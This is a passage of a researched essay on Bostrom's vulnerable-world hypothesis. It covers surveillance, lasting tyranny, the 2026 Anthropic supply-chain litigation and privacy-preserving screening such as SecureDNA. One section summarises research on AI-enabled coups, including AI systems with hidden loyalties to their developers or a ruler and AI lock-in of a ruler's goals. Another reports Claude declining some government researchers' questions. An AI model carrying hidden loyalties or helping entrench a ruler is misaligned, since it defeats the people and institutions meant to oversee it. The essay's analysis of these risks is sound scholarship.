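Some defenders of Enlightenment values have used Bostrom's argument to make a case for political liberty. They say liberty speeds up discovery, which produces protection as well as danger. If every black ball has an antidote, such as a vaccine for a germ, humanity should want many people searching at once. In the simplest version, the urn holds only one black ball and its antidote. Drawing them one at a time gives an even chance of getting the black ball first, a risk that drawing both together removes.

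This advantage nearly disappears when the urn is larger. Suppose it holds *M* balls, including one black ball and one antidote, and people draw them at random in groups of *k*. The two balls land in the same group with probability (*k* − 1)/(*M* − 1), and otherwise either is equally likely to come first. The antidote therefore arrives in time with probability

½ + (*k* − 1) / (2(*M* − 1))

With 100 balls drawn one at a time, that is 50%. Drawing ten at a time raises it only to about 55%. Searching more widely helps much only if each group contains a large share of all possible discoveries.

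The case for faster discovery is better, because it shortens the wait for an antidote. If an unprotected civilization has a 10% chance of devastation each year, it has about a 12% chance of surviving a 20-year wait and a 35% chance of surviving a 10-year wait. But this assumes that an antidote protects people as soon as somebody discovers it. A vaccine may have to reach billions of people, and an attacker may need to succeed only once. Faster progress would also bring the next black ball sooner.

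The Covid-19 pandemic illustrates both points. In January 2020 a team led by the Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen released the genome of the new coronavirus through a foreign colleague, without official permission. Vaccine designers elsewhere started work within days, and the Chinese authorities closed Zhang's laboratory for "rectification". Control over scientists made the world less safe in this case. But even with the genome public, Britain and the United States did not begin mass vaccination until December, by which time more than 1.5 million people had died.

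Liberty also produces dangerous knowledge, and there would be no defence against a dominant recipe. In Nielsen's black-hole example, the only protection would probably be to suppress the branches of science that led to the recipe. A society could suppress one narrow field and remain free in nearly every other respect. Liberty is therefore a much stronger argument against persecuting scientists and hiding outbreaks than against restricting a few lines of research.

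### Mapping technologies and reducing totalitarianism

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a 2024 paper in the University of Pittsburgh's philosophy-of-science archive, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković looked for something governments could do before building a surveillance system. He presented his proposals more as additions to Bostrom's policies than as criticisms of them.

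Ćirković thought that Bostrom relied too much on the image of blind draws from an urn. He suggested that researchers could instead map the "tech tree", the network of inventions in which each depends on others, and find the dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He compared this to a mechanic's knowledge of roughly what each part of a car does and which parts are likely to fail, even when a breakdown seems hopelessly complicated to the driver. Forecasters already compare possible technologies in fields such as aerospace by combining expert surveys, patent searches and computer simulations. Ćirković conceded that nobody is close to a complete map, but pointed out that many confident claims about what technology could never do have proved wrong.

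A mechanic, however, works on a machine that somebody has already designed and that has broken down many times before. A map of future technology would be least reliable about inventions that depend on undiscovered science, which are the ones that matter most. A good map would also be dangerous. Nielsen describes how Ted Taylor, a leading designer of American nuclear weapons, told a writer that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. A published map of black balls would give similar hints about all of them, so the mapmakers would have to keep parts of it secret.

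Ćirković's other proposal was to reduce the "apocalyptic residual", the people who want to destroy civilization. He suggested that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of them. He called this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution, loses her faith in humanity and invites aliens to invade. If totalitarianism does have this effect, mass surveillance that drifted towards it would create more of the attackers it was supposed to catch.

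A novel is not evidence of how often this happens. Ayman al-Zawahiri is a possible real example, since some biographers think torture in Egyptian prisons made him more extreme. But Asahara, Kaczynski and probably the sender of the anthrax letters lived in democracies. Bostrom's calculation also suggests the effect is limited. If halving the number of willing attackers would lower the risk by only about 7.5 percentage points, doubling it would raise the risk by no more than that. The effect would matter most just after an invention, when few people could use it.

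### Did Bostrom argue for surveillance?

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) criticized much existential risk research for relying on a narrow, technology-centred view of the future. They cited Bostrom's paper as an example of where this leads, describing it as an argument for extreme, ubiquitous surveillance and policing that an authoritarian state might take over. Several readers objected that this misrepresented Bostrom, since he had not reached an overall verdict. Ćirković defended Bostrom in a similar way against other critics. In his reading, Bostrom's measures increase the potential for totalitarianism only in proportion to the size of the threat.

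Bostrom's critics answered that what readers are likely to conclude matters as well as his caveats. He had published in a policy journal, and the paper's opening summary of policy implications stated that a general ability to deal with inventions that let individuals kill on a vast scale "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance".

Cremer and Kemp were wrong about Bostrom's conclusion, because he never recommended building a surveillance system now. But they had reason to worry about how officials might use his paper, since someone who read only the summary could easily mistake its conditional argument for advice.

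Cremer and Kemp's more substantial objection was to the assumption that nobody can stop a technology. During the Vietnam War the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 treaty prohibited hostile modification of the environment, and they think it seems to have curtailed further research. If such bans work, governments have an alternative to watching everyone. They also asked why it should be easier to speed up some technologies and slow down others worldwide than to ban the dangerous ones.

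The weather treaty is an encouraging precedent, but it dealt with an easy case. Changing the weather took aircraft and government money, and it was never a very effective weapon, so states lost little by giving it up. A ban on something that one person could do in private would still need some means of enforcement. Speeding up a defence is easier in one respect, because a country can pay for vaccines without anyone else's agreement.

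The later book version of *Democratising Risk* adds evidence about how governments act when frightened. Cremer and Kemp describe a "Stomp Reflex", in which governments use emergency powers to strengthen their own authority. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more deaths where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This finding counts against assuming that a government with greater powers will protect people better. It does not prove that the powers caused the deaths, because badly run states may both claim more powers and handle disasters worse.

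## The risk of lasting tyranny set against the risk of attack

No tyranny has yet proved permanent, though a few have lasted for generations. A permanent one would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody, because humanity would lose most of its potential forever. People might be healthy and well fed, but they could never again change their rulers, correct their society's mistakes or choose another way to live. The totalitarian governments of the twentieth century killed more than 100 million civilians but were not existential catastrophes, because they fell or softened and later generations recovered. Surveillance could therefore create an existential risk of its own if it helped a tyranny become permanent.

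### How totalitarian governments ended

In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked whether past totalitarian governments were bound to fail or could have lasted much longer. He called a government totalitarian if it tried to remake human nature, which required an official ideology, a single party, police terror and control of the press, the army and the economy. Ordinary dictators mainly want to stay in power, and their governments have often been durable.

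Caplan argued that Hitler had no serious opponents at home and could have ruled for life if he had started fewer wars. That is a little too strong, since German officers nearly killed him with a bomb in July 1944. But his government survived the plot and fell only when the Allies conquered Germany, after twelve years of Nazi rule.

Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Stalin's successor, Nikita Khrushchev, killed far fewer people and released most of the slave labourers. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives, though under a dictatorship. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev as leader. He lost control of his moderate reforms, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

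Caplan argued that these totalitarian systems collapsed because new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth to maintain them, not because the systems worked badly. Communist rule was most secure when Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. On his account, a totalitarian party's main problem is therefore succession. In every generation it has to find a leader who still believes in the system, because a single leader who secretly doubts it can undo it.

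Freer countries made succession harder because senior officials could see that foreigners were richer and happier, and many lost faith in their own system. A government could cut off contact with the outside world, as North Korea and Communist Albania did, but it would then miss foreign ideas and fall behind. Caplan expected its neighbours to overwhelm it in the long run. North Korea is some evidence against that prediction, since one family has ruled it for nearly 80 years, has passed power from father to son twice, and now has nuclear weapons to deter anyone who might remove it.

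Caplan acknowledged that he had few cases to work from, and that the linked collapses in the Soviet bloc counted as only one. His history shows that totalitarian rule could have lasted longer than it did, but gives much less evidence about whether it could last for ever.

### What could make one permanent

If a world government became totalitarian, its officials would have no freer country to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind any rival. Caplan thought that a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's novel *1984*, would be nearly as stable.

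Caplan expected any world government to begin democratically, perhaps over several centuries, as countries formed unions like the European Union and gave international agencies more power over shared dangers. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replied that if that democracy decayed, nobody would be left outside to help. He was especially afraid that exaggerated warnings of doom would be used to justify creating a world government. But he accepted that if humanity would perish without drastic action, a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil.

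Caplan thought that better surveillance was unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer. The Soviet Union after Stalin kept a whole nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real danger to such a government is an official who seems loyal but has private doubts, which cameras cannot record. Caplan worried more about brain scans that could reveal such doubts, drugs or genetic selection that could make people docile, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely.

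If Caplan was right, a surveillance system in one country is less dangerous than it looks, and the greatest danger comes from combining it with a world authority. Bostrom's general protection against black balls requires both. Caplan's point about private doubts may be out of date, because software can now search years of an official's messages and contacts for signs of disloyalty. It would make many mistakes, but false alarms matter much less to a dictator than to a police force in a free country, because a dictator can reject a hundred loyal candidates for every real sceptic and still find a successor.

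Caplan estimated the probability that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 more. He also gave estimates that depended on what else happened.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
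| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of independent countries falls to one | 25% |

The last two rows differ by a factor of 250, so Caplan's estimate depends far more on world government than on genetics. His figures are consistent only if he put the chance of a world government at 20% or less, because a higher chance multiplied by 25% would exceed 5%. He called the exercise guesswork, but defended it because others can at least see from a number how seriously he takes the risk. His 5% is for a tyranny lasting a thousand years, so the chance of a permanent one must be lower, though a government that had survived that long might well survive much longer.

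### A system waiting for its next owner

One objection to surveillance is that it could lead to "turnkey totalitarianism" even if the people who build it mean well. Bostrom quoted a version of this objection by Julian Sanchez, an American writer on privacy. Sanchez imagined compulsory cameras in every home that officials could switch on only with a warrant, and supposed that the officials obeyed the law scrupulously for many years. Even then, the cameras would be hard to remove, and a later government could turn them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence in its own judgment.

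In the 1930s the Dutch government built one of the most complete population registers in Europe, which recorded people's religion for ordinary administrative reasons. The German occupiers took it over in 1940 and used it to find Jews, and the officials who had designed it had no way to stop them. About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands were killed, compared with fewer than half in Belgium. Historians disagree about how much of this difference was due to the register, since the Germans also had a firmer hold on the Dutch administration.

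Bostrom argued, in the first of his two replies, that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a crisis, and so might even lower the risk of totalitarianism. He was right that frightened legislatures act hastily, as Congress did with the PATRIOT Act. The weakness of this reply is that the careful system would exist even if no crisis ever came.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a crisis in the next 50 years that would lead a government to build a crude system in panic, and a 10% chance that such a system would end in lasting tyranny. The risk of lasting tyranny from waiting is then 2%. Now suppose the government builds a careful system today, which prevents the crude one, but each year there is a 0.1% chance that somebody captures the careful system and establishes a lasting tyranny. Over 50 years the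 risk is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 4.9%. The careful system is safer than the crude one would have been, but building it more than doubles the total risk. Building it would be safer than waiting only if the yearly chance of capture were below about 0.04%. If the chance of a crisis were 80%, the risk from waiting would be 8%, and Bostrom's reply would hold.

The comparison still favors the careful system too much, because it assumes that the safeguards would survive a crisis. A public frightened enough to accept a crude system would probably also let officials remove the limits on an existing one. Bostrom wanted the system ready in advance because it would take years to build, but that delay also protects people from a panicking government, since fear may fade before the work is finished. Building the system early removes this protection, because a government with the cameras already in place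 only has to change the rules.

The first reply is therefore convincing only if a crisis is very likely or if removing the safeguards would be harder than building a new system. Bostrom suggested that the system should operate only with the consent of several independent parties. This would help against a single corrupt official, but a ruler who could appoint or threaten all the parties could obtain their consent. Legislators could get part of the benefit at much less risk by agreeing in calm times on strict limits for emergency surveillance, without building the system. That would not help if an attack came within days of the first warning.

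### How much added risk is worth bearing

Bostrom's second reply was that even if a surveillance system did make totalitarianism more likely, protection from mass killing might be worth the added risk. A simple model shows that whether it is worth the risk depends on the numbers.

Let *v* be the probability of a catastrophe without the monitoring, *r* the share of that risk the monitoring would prevent, and *C* the loss if the catastrophe happened. Let *t* be the amount by which monitoring raises the probability of lasting tyranny, and *T* the loss from such a tyranny. If nothing else matters, the monitoring is worthwhile only if

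*v* · *r* · *C* > *t* · *T*

If *v* = 5%, *r* = 50% and *C* = *T*, the monitoring lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2.5 percentage points, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of lasting tyranny by less than that. These values are only illustrative, and changing them changes the limit a great deal.

| Example | *v* | *r* | *T* compared with *C* | Limit on *t*, in percentage points |
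|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 5% | 50% | Equal | 2.5 |
| A less likely catastrophe | 1% | 50% | Equal | 0.5 |
| Milder measures already prevent most of what monitoring would | 5% | 10% | Equal | 0.5 |
| Humanity would recover from the attack but not from the tyranny | 5% | 50% | Ten times as bad | 0.25 |
| The attack would cause extinction, and tyranny is half as bad | 5% | 50% | Half as bad | 5 |

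The fourth example is closest to Bostrom's own hypothesis, because people could recover from most events that meet his threshold for devastation. The third example matters when a government already screens laboratories and suppliers. Mass surveillance should then get credit only for preventing attacks that the screening would miss.

Caplan's figures can go into the same formula. He puts the probability of lasting tyranny at 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall and 25% if there is a single state, a difference of 24.9 percentage points. If a world state with good surveillance prevented 90% of catastrophic attacks, and an attack was as bad as the tyranny, the world state would be worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack exceeded about 28% over the 1,000 years, or roughly one in 3,000 per year. Somebody who thought the risk was higher could accept Caplan's estimates and still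 favour a world state. However, world government may not account for the whole difference between his two figures, since the conditions that produced a single state might also favour tyranny.

The model also treats the two disasters as separate, although each can make the other more likely. A terrible attack might frighten people into accepting a dictator, so preventing attacks could also prevent some tyranny. But a tyranny might be worse than other governments at preventing catastrophes. Caplan noted that people under totalitarian rule are afraid to report bad news, and that Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Germany was about to invade. He added that such governments have been good at tasks that mainly take force and resources, such as building nuclear weapons quickly.

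Nobody knows the inputs well. The value of *v* depends on weapons that do not exist and on how many people would use them. Nobody can measure *r* without examples of the attackers the system is supposed to catch. *t* is hard to estimate because no democracy has run anything like the High-tech Panopticon, and the dictatorships that watched their citizens most closely were already tyrannies when the surveillance began. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the comparison could be wrong by a factor of 27 in either direction.

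The ratio of *C* to *T* depends partly on a moral judgment. Caplan wondered whether an eternity of totalitarianism would be worse than extinction. Others might think that most lives under a dictatorship would still be worth living. The model therefore cannot settle whether to build a surveillance system, but it can help to compare two measures. If both would prevent about the same share of attacks, the one that gives a future ruler less power is better, whatever the other values are.

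### Ruling without informers or soldiers

Drexler warned in 1986 that machines might do the work of a dictator's informers and soldiers. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that coups have usually needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse, and that sufficiently capable AI systems could replace these people.

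Davidson and colleagues described three ways AI could enable a coup. A head of state could have military or government systems built to obey him instead of the law. The developers of a system could make it loyal to themselves, and this would remain hidden after other institutions had come to depend on it. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into computers. They recommended that AI systems refuse to help with coups, that outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties, and that no small group have sole access to the most powerful ones.

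Davidson and colleagues are warning about what systems more capable than those of 2025 might make possible, and their argument is not evidence that such coups are close. It does answer one of Caplan's doubts. He thought it highly implausible that the first country to make a technological breakthrough could keep it to itself long enough to subdue the world. They replied in effect that AI might speed up AI research and so widen a small lead. A coup within one country would also need a much smaller lead than world conquest.

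AI might also remove a dictator's need for a loyal successor. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AI systems at least as capable as people could preserve a ruler's goals exactly and enforce them for millions of years. This would require systems that reliably pursue the goals they are given, and nobody has yet shown how to build them. If somebody did, Caplan's main reason for expecting tyrannies to soften would no longer apply.

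Evidence about today's surveillance comes mainly from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared police contracts for facial-recognition systems with news reports of unrest, and found that local governments bought more of these systems after protests. They then used the weather to test whether the systems reduced protest, since people protest more readily on fine days. Good weather led to fewer additional protests in places that had already bought more facial recognition. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of cities, because local officials do not control the weather. But news reports miss many protests in China, and a place that buys cameras may tighten control in other ways at the same time.

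In November 2022, after a fire killed at least ten people in Ürümqi, crowds in many Chinese cities demonstrated against the country's Covid restrictions, and some called for Xi Jinping to resign. The police then used phone data and cameras to trace participants, and detained some. Within weeks the government had dropped most of the restrictions. Surveillance did not prevent the protests or save the policy, but it made organizing more protests much more dangerous. These results suggest that surveillance helps an authoritarian government contain unrest. They cover only a few years, so they are weak evidence about whether such a government would last for centuries.

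### Anthropic and the Department of War

In 2026 American courts took up the question of who may refuse to help with surveillance. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was using Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the company had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept similar wording, and the company refused on February 26.

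The *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* records Anthropic's argument that Claude was not ready for safe use in either role. The department denied that it wanted to use Claude in these ways. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported that its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans and pointed out that this was illegal. On the department's account, then, the disagreement was about who should set the limits.

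On March 3 Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which let the department keep the company's products out of its own systems and its contractors' work. He used two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

In California, a federal judge suspended the first designation in March and ruled against it in August, and the court permanently barred the government from enforcing it. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the judge called the designation unlawful retaliation. The law in that case concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system.

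Anthropic lost the other case on September 25, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the law in this case covers a risk from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority also found that the designation was a response to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements about AI safety. The dissenting judge thought this law, too, required malicious intent.

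The majority relied partly on two incidents. Claude had declined to help with some government researchers' questions, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared deaths if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government's version of Claude after delivery. The court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

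On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and warned that the ruling would discourage developers from adopting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On November 18, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably grant one, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early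 December, so the second designation remained in force.

The department has a serious argument, since an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters, and soldiers need to know before an operation whether their software will work. But *AI-Enabled Coups* describes an AI system that refuses some orders as one of the main protections against a ruler who no longer needs human cooperation. The appeals court's decision lets the department exclude a supplier because its software might refuse. It does not force Anthropic to take part in surveillance, so companies can still refuse if they are willing to lose the business.

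A promise to use AI lawfully protects people only as well as the law does. The NSA's telephone programme ran for years before appeals courts ruled it illegal, and agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without warrants. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, did not fully support either the military's position or Anthropic's. EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) argued that people's exposure to surveillance should not depend on private negotiations between the military and an AI company, and blamed Congress for failing to pass privacy safeguards. A statute would bind every supplier and every agency, whereas Anthropic's terms protected only Americans, and only from surveillance that used Claude.

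## Privacy-preserving monitoring and defence without surveillance, 2018 to 2026

Laws can forbid officials to misuse information about people, but some cryptographers and writers on existential risk want to build monitoring systems that keep officials from learning most of that information. A later government would then inherit less power. Others would rather develop defences that make attacks fail, which would leave less reason to watch anyone.

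*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes a property that Drexler had suggested calling structured transparency. A system has this property to the extent that it enforces rules, fixed in advance, about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with the knowledge. One of the paper's examples is an airport dog that smells explosives. The dog can find a bomb without revealing what else is in the suitcase, whereas Oppenheimer's screwdriver would have exposed everything. A secret ballot is another example, because it reveals the total without revealing how each person voted.

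Trask and colleagues divided the task into five parts and illustrated each with a letter.

| Component | What it means | In the case of a letter |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The envelope |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot work out more than the sender meant to reveal | Leaving personal details out of the letter |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | The signature |
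| Output verification | The recipient can check that nobody tampered with the process | A wax seal |
| Flow governance | Everyone with a stake has a guarantee that the agreed rules will hold | A safe with a combination lock |

Older institutions seldom manage all five together. Anyone who receives information can copy it and use it for something else. Information also comes in bundles, so a barman who checks a customer's age on her driving licence sees her name and address too. And an overseer who checks that nobody abuses the data usually has to see it himself, so he needs oversight too.

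Modern cryptography can help a good deal with bundling and oversight. A phone can prove that its owner is over 18 without revealing her date of birth, and an auditor can run an agreed test on records that stay encrypted. Physicists have adapted similar methods for arms control, which might let an inspector confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design. Such methods might one day also address the concern about company secrets that counted against biological weapons inspections in 2001.

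Copying is harder to prevent, and Trask and colleagues conceded that nobody can ever fully prevent it. They also warned that the tools work just as well for bad purposes. For example, a secret police force could use them to search everyone's messages for criticism of the president and learn nothing else about anybody. This would be tyrannical even though it would protect privacy in nearly every technical sense.

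### Drexler's sealed search

In *Security without Dystopia*, Drexler (2024) applied structured transparency to counterterrorism. In his sketch, AI systems inside a secure computing facility search rich sources of data for signs of a hijacking, a bomb or a biological attack. The systems may follow any clue but may report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators can ask a limited number of questions about particular cases. Strong evidence of a serious threat unlocks more data, much as a subpoena does. Several parties must agree to the most sensitive steps, and overseers can withdraw access if officials abuse it.

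Drexler wrote that such a system could reliably rule out mass surveillance. It may rule out mass surveillance by human investigators, but the machines would still carry it out. His design limits who sees the results without reducing how much data is collected, and a ruler who could replace the people holding the keys could open all of it.

The limit on questions also means that investigators miss plotters. In the earlier example, a search of a country of 100 million people flags 99 plotters and about 100,000 innocent people. If investigators may open only 5,000 files a year and cannot tell which flags are most likely to be correct, they will reach about five of the plotters. A larger allowance would catch more plotters and expose more innocent people. Encryption can hide innocent people's data from investigators, but it does not make the search better at recognizing plotters.

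Drexler wrote that complexity, reliability and trust become bigger challenges as the system grows. He offered his sketch as a direction for research, and nobody has built anything like it for counter-terrorism.

### Checking a DNA order without reading it

SecureDNA, a free service that a Swiss foundation launched in late 2022, is a much narrower system that already works. It lets companies that make DNA to order check whether an order contains part of a dangerous pathogen. The check has to be private because customers' designs may be trade secrets and a public list of worrying sequences might help an attacker. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips and colleagues, 2024) explains how to compare an order with the list without either side seeing the other's data.

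Software at the DNA company cuts the order into overlapping pieces, the shortest 30 letters long. The list of hazards contains similar pieces from dangerous viruses and toxins, along with some altered versions that would probably still work. The designers removed pieces that also occur in harmless genes. The system then only has to check whether any piece of the order is on the list.

Baum and colleagues' method scrambles both sets of pieces with the same one-way function, which is easy to compute and very hard to reverse, and then compares the results. The scrambling depends on a secret key that neither the DNA company nor the database holds. DNA has only four letters, so there are 4³⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible pieces of 30 letters. If there were no key, a determined snooper with enough computers could scramble every one of them and look up the answers. Separate computers, called keyservers,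 hold the key and limit how many pieces anyone can scramble.

The keyservers have to apply the key to a piece of DNA without seeing the DNA. A toy version with small numbers shows how this works. Every result is the remainder after division by 23.

1. The DNA company turns a piece of the order into a number, say 4. It picks a random number, 3, and computes 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. It sends 18 to the keyserver.
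2. The keyserver holds the secret key, 5. It computes 18⁵, which leaves a remainder of 3, and sends 3 back.
3. The company cancels its random number by raising the answer to the fourth power. 3⁴ = 81, which leaves 12. (This works because the powers repeat every 11 steps, so cubing a number and then raising the result to the fourth power, 12 steps in all, is the same as taking one step.)
4. The company sends 12 to the database, which holds the hazards scrambled with the same key. If 12 is among them, the piece is on the list.

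The company would have got the same answer by applying the key directly, since 4⁵ = 1,024 also leaves a remainder of 12. But the keyserver's operator saw only 18, which could have come from any piece, and the company never saw the key, 5. Anyone could work backwards from numbers this small, so real systems use numbers so large that nobody knows a practical way to do it.

Someone who stole the whole key could still try every possible piece, so no single computer holds it. The designers split it into shares, for example five, so that any three can do the calculation together but two reveal nothing. The keyservers also renew the shares regularly, so a thief would have to break into three keyservers between renewals.

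The database returns one of three answers: accepted, alert or denied. It also signs a dated record that the company can keep as proof of screening. A laboratory with permission to work on a listed virus can attach an electronic exemption approved by its biosafety officer.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on more than 150,000 genes and shorter pieces that companies in the United States, Europe and China had already made. More than 99% passed, and every gene the system would have denied was closely related to a listed hazard. They estimated that $50,000 worth of central hardware could screen all orders worldwide for the next five years. These are the developers' own figures, but the low rate of false alarms is plausible because the software looks for exact matches to long strings of letters, a method that cannot identify a terrorist's intentions.

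### Who writes the list

If enough keyservers stay honest, their operators learn nothing about an order. The database operator learns its length, any matches with the list and possibly whether it overlaps with other orders. The DNA company sees the order because it has to make the DNA. Cryptography cannot force a company to check its orders. That takes a law or a customer who insists on it. Baum and colleagues also expect tools for designing new proteins to make screening gradually less effective, even where companies use it.

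Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, independently examined the working software. They found a weakness in how the computers identified one another, which a later version fixed, but they did not break the cryptography. They could not check the monitoring that the SecureDNA team also relies on to catch abuse, because its code is not public.

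The hardest question is who decides what goes on the list. Baum and colleagues wanted nobody to know the full list, so that a scientist who noticed a new threat could add it without making it public. When they wrote, every entry was a publicly known hazard. As Sherman and colleagues describe the system, a curator fills the list, and the SecureDNA Foundation issues the root certificates on which all the others depend. The system will accurately compare an order with whatever the curator has entered. If somebody added a harmless gene to hurt a rival company, the encryption would help to hide the addition.

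This abuse would probably be discovered, because the customer would be refused and could complain. A secret list is much more dangerous when a match sends a silent report to the police, since the people affected may never find out.

Nielsen has asked whether strong guarantees could cover an entire surveillance system, including the people who run it, a goal he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". Such a system would detect and suppress catastrophic threats while leaving people at least as free as they are today. By "provable" he means mathematical proof where possible and very strong practical safeguards elsewhere. He is encouraged that most surveillance agencies have developed with little outside oversight or competition, because this suggests that people have not yet tried many obvious improvements.

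Nielsen acknowledges that he leaves most of the system unspecified. He does not settle exactly what "beneficial" means, who would judge it, or how the system would detect a threat nobody had seen before. He also thinks surveillance tends towards monopoly, which would make competition hard to provide. As evidence that surveillance can be fairly harmless, he says that Apple, Google and the NSA have apparently done less damage to individuals than he would have predicted in 2000. Courts, journalists and the fear of losing customers are probably much of the reason, and no design can guarantee that these checks will last.

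### Scanning on people's own phones

In August 2021 Apple announced a plan to detect known images of child sexual abuse in photographs uploaded to iCloud. The iPhone would compute a fingerprint of each photograph and compare it with a list, using cryptography related to SecureDNA's. Apple would learn nothing until an account had about 30 matches, and its staff would then look at the matching pictures. The list would contain only images that child-protection organizations under at least two governments had each supplied, so that no single government could easily add something else. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

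This was an unusually careful design by the standards of structured transparency, but within two weeks programmers had extracted the fingerprinting software and produced unrelated pictures with the same fingerprint. Privacy groups protested that governments would demand additions to the list. Apple postponed the plan in September and abandoned it in December 2022.

In October 2021 fourteen security researchers, including Schneier, published *Bugs in Our Pockets*, a general critique of scanning on people's phones. Their main objection was that software able to search a phone for one kind of picture can search it for anything. A government would only have to get the list of search targets changed, and the phone's owner could not tell. Scanning on the phone could also reach everything stored there, not just what people had uploaded to a company's data centre. Criminals could study the software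 on their own phones until they learned to evade it. The researchers concluded that such scanning would endanger everyone's security without reliably preventing crime.

Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, was an author of both this critique and the SecureDNA paper. The two positions are compatible. A DNA company sells a potentially dangerous material and can reasonably check an order before filling it, whereas a phone holds much of its owner's private life, and the owner is not requesting anything.

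The same argument has lasted longer in the European Union. In May 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging companies to look for abuse material. Mondaq's *Chat Control* explains that these orders could have covered services with end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading messages in transit. Software would therefore have had to check messages on the user's device before encrypting them. The European Parliament excluded encrypted services from its version in November 2023. Two years later the member states dropped compulsory scanning from theirs, but Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes critics who feared that companies would be pressured to scan "voluntarily".

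A temporary exemption from EU privacy law allows companies to scan unencrypted messages. It lapsed in April 2026, and EU member states restored it in July for almost two years, as The Brussels Times' *EU approves temporary law for online platforms to resume child abuse detection* reported. The new version excludes end-to-end encrypted messages. According to bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"*, this rules out on-device scanning, which the previous exemption permitted.

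Negotiators were still arguing over a permanent law in early December 2026. They had provisionally left encrypted content out of it, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*, reported that Parliament wanted searches to cover only known material, target individual users and require a judge's approval. The Commission and the member states disagreed, and the next round of talks was due on December 8.

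Restricting scans to known material limits false alarms, as SecureDNA's exact matching does. Software can recognize a copy of a known image with few mistakes, but it will raise many more false alarms when it has to classify new images or detect an adult grooming a child. Police have no list of known messages for a biological attack, so scanning phones would probably be even less useful against one than against child sexual abuse.

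### Shields that watch one another

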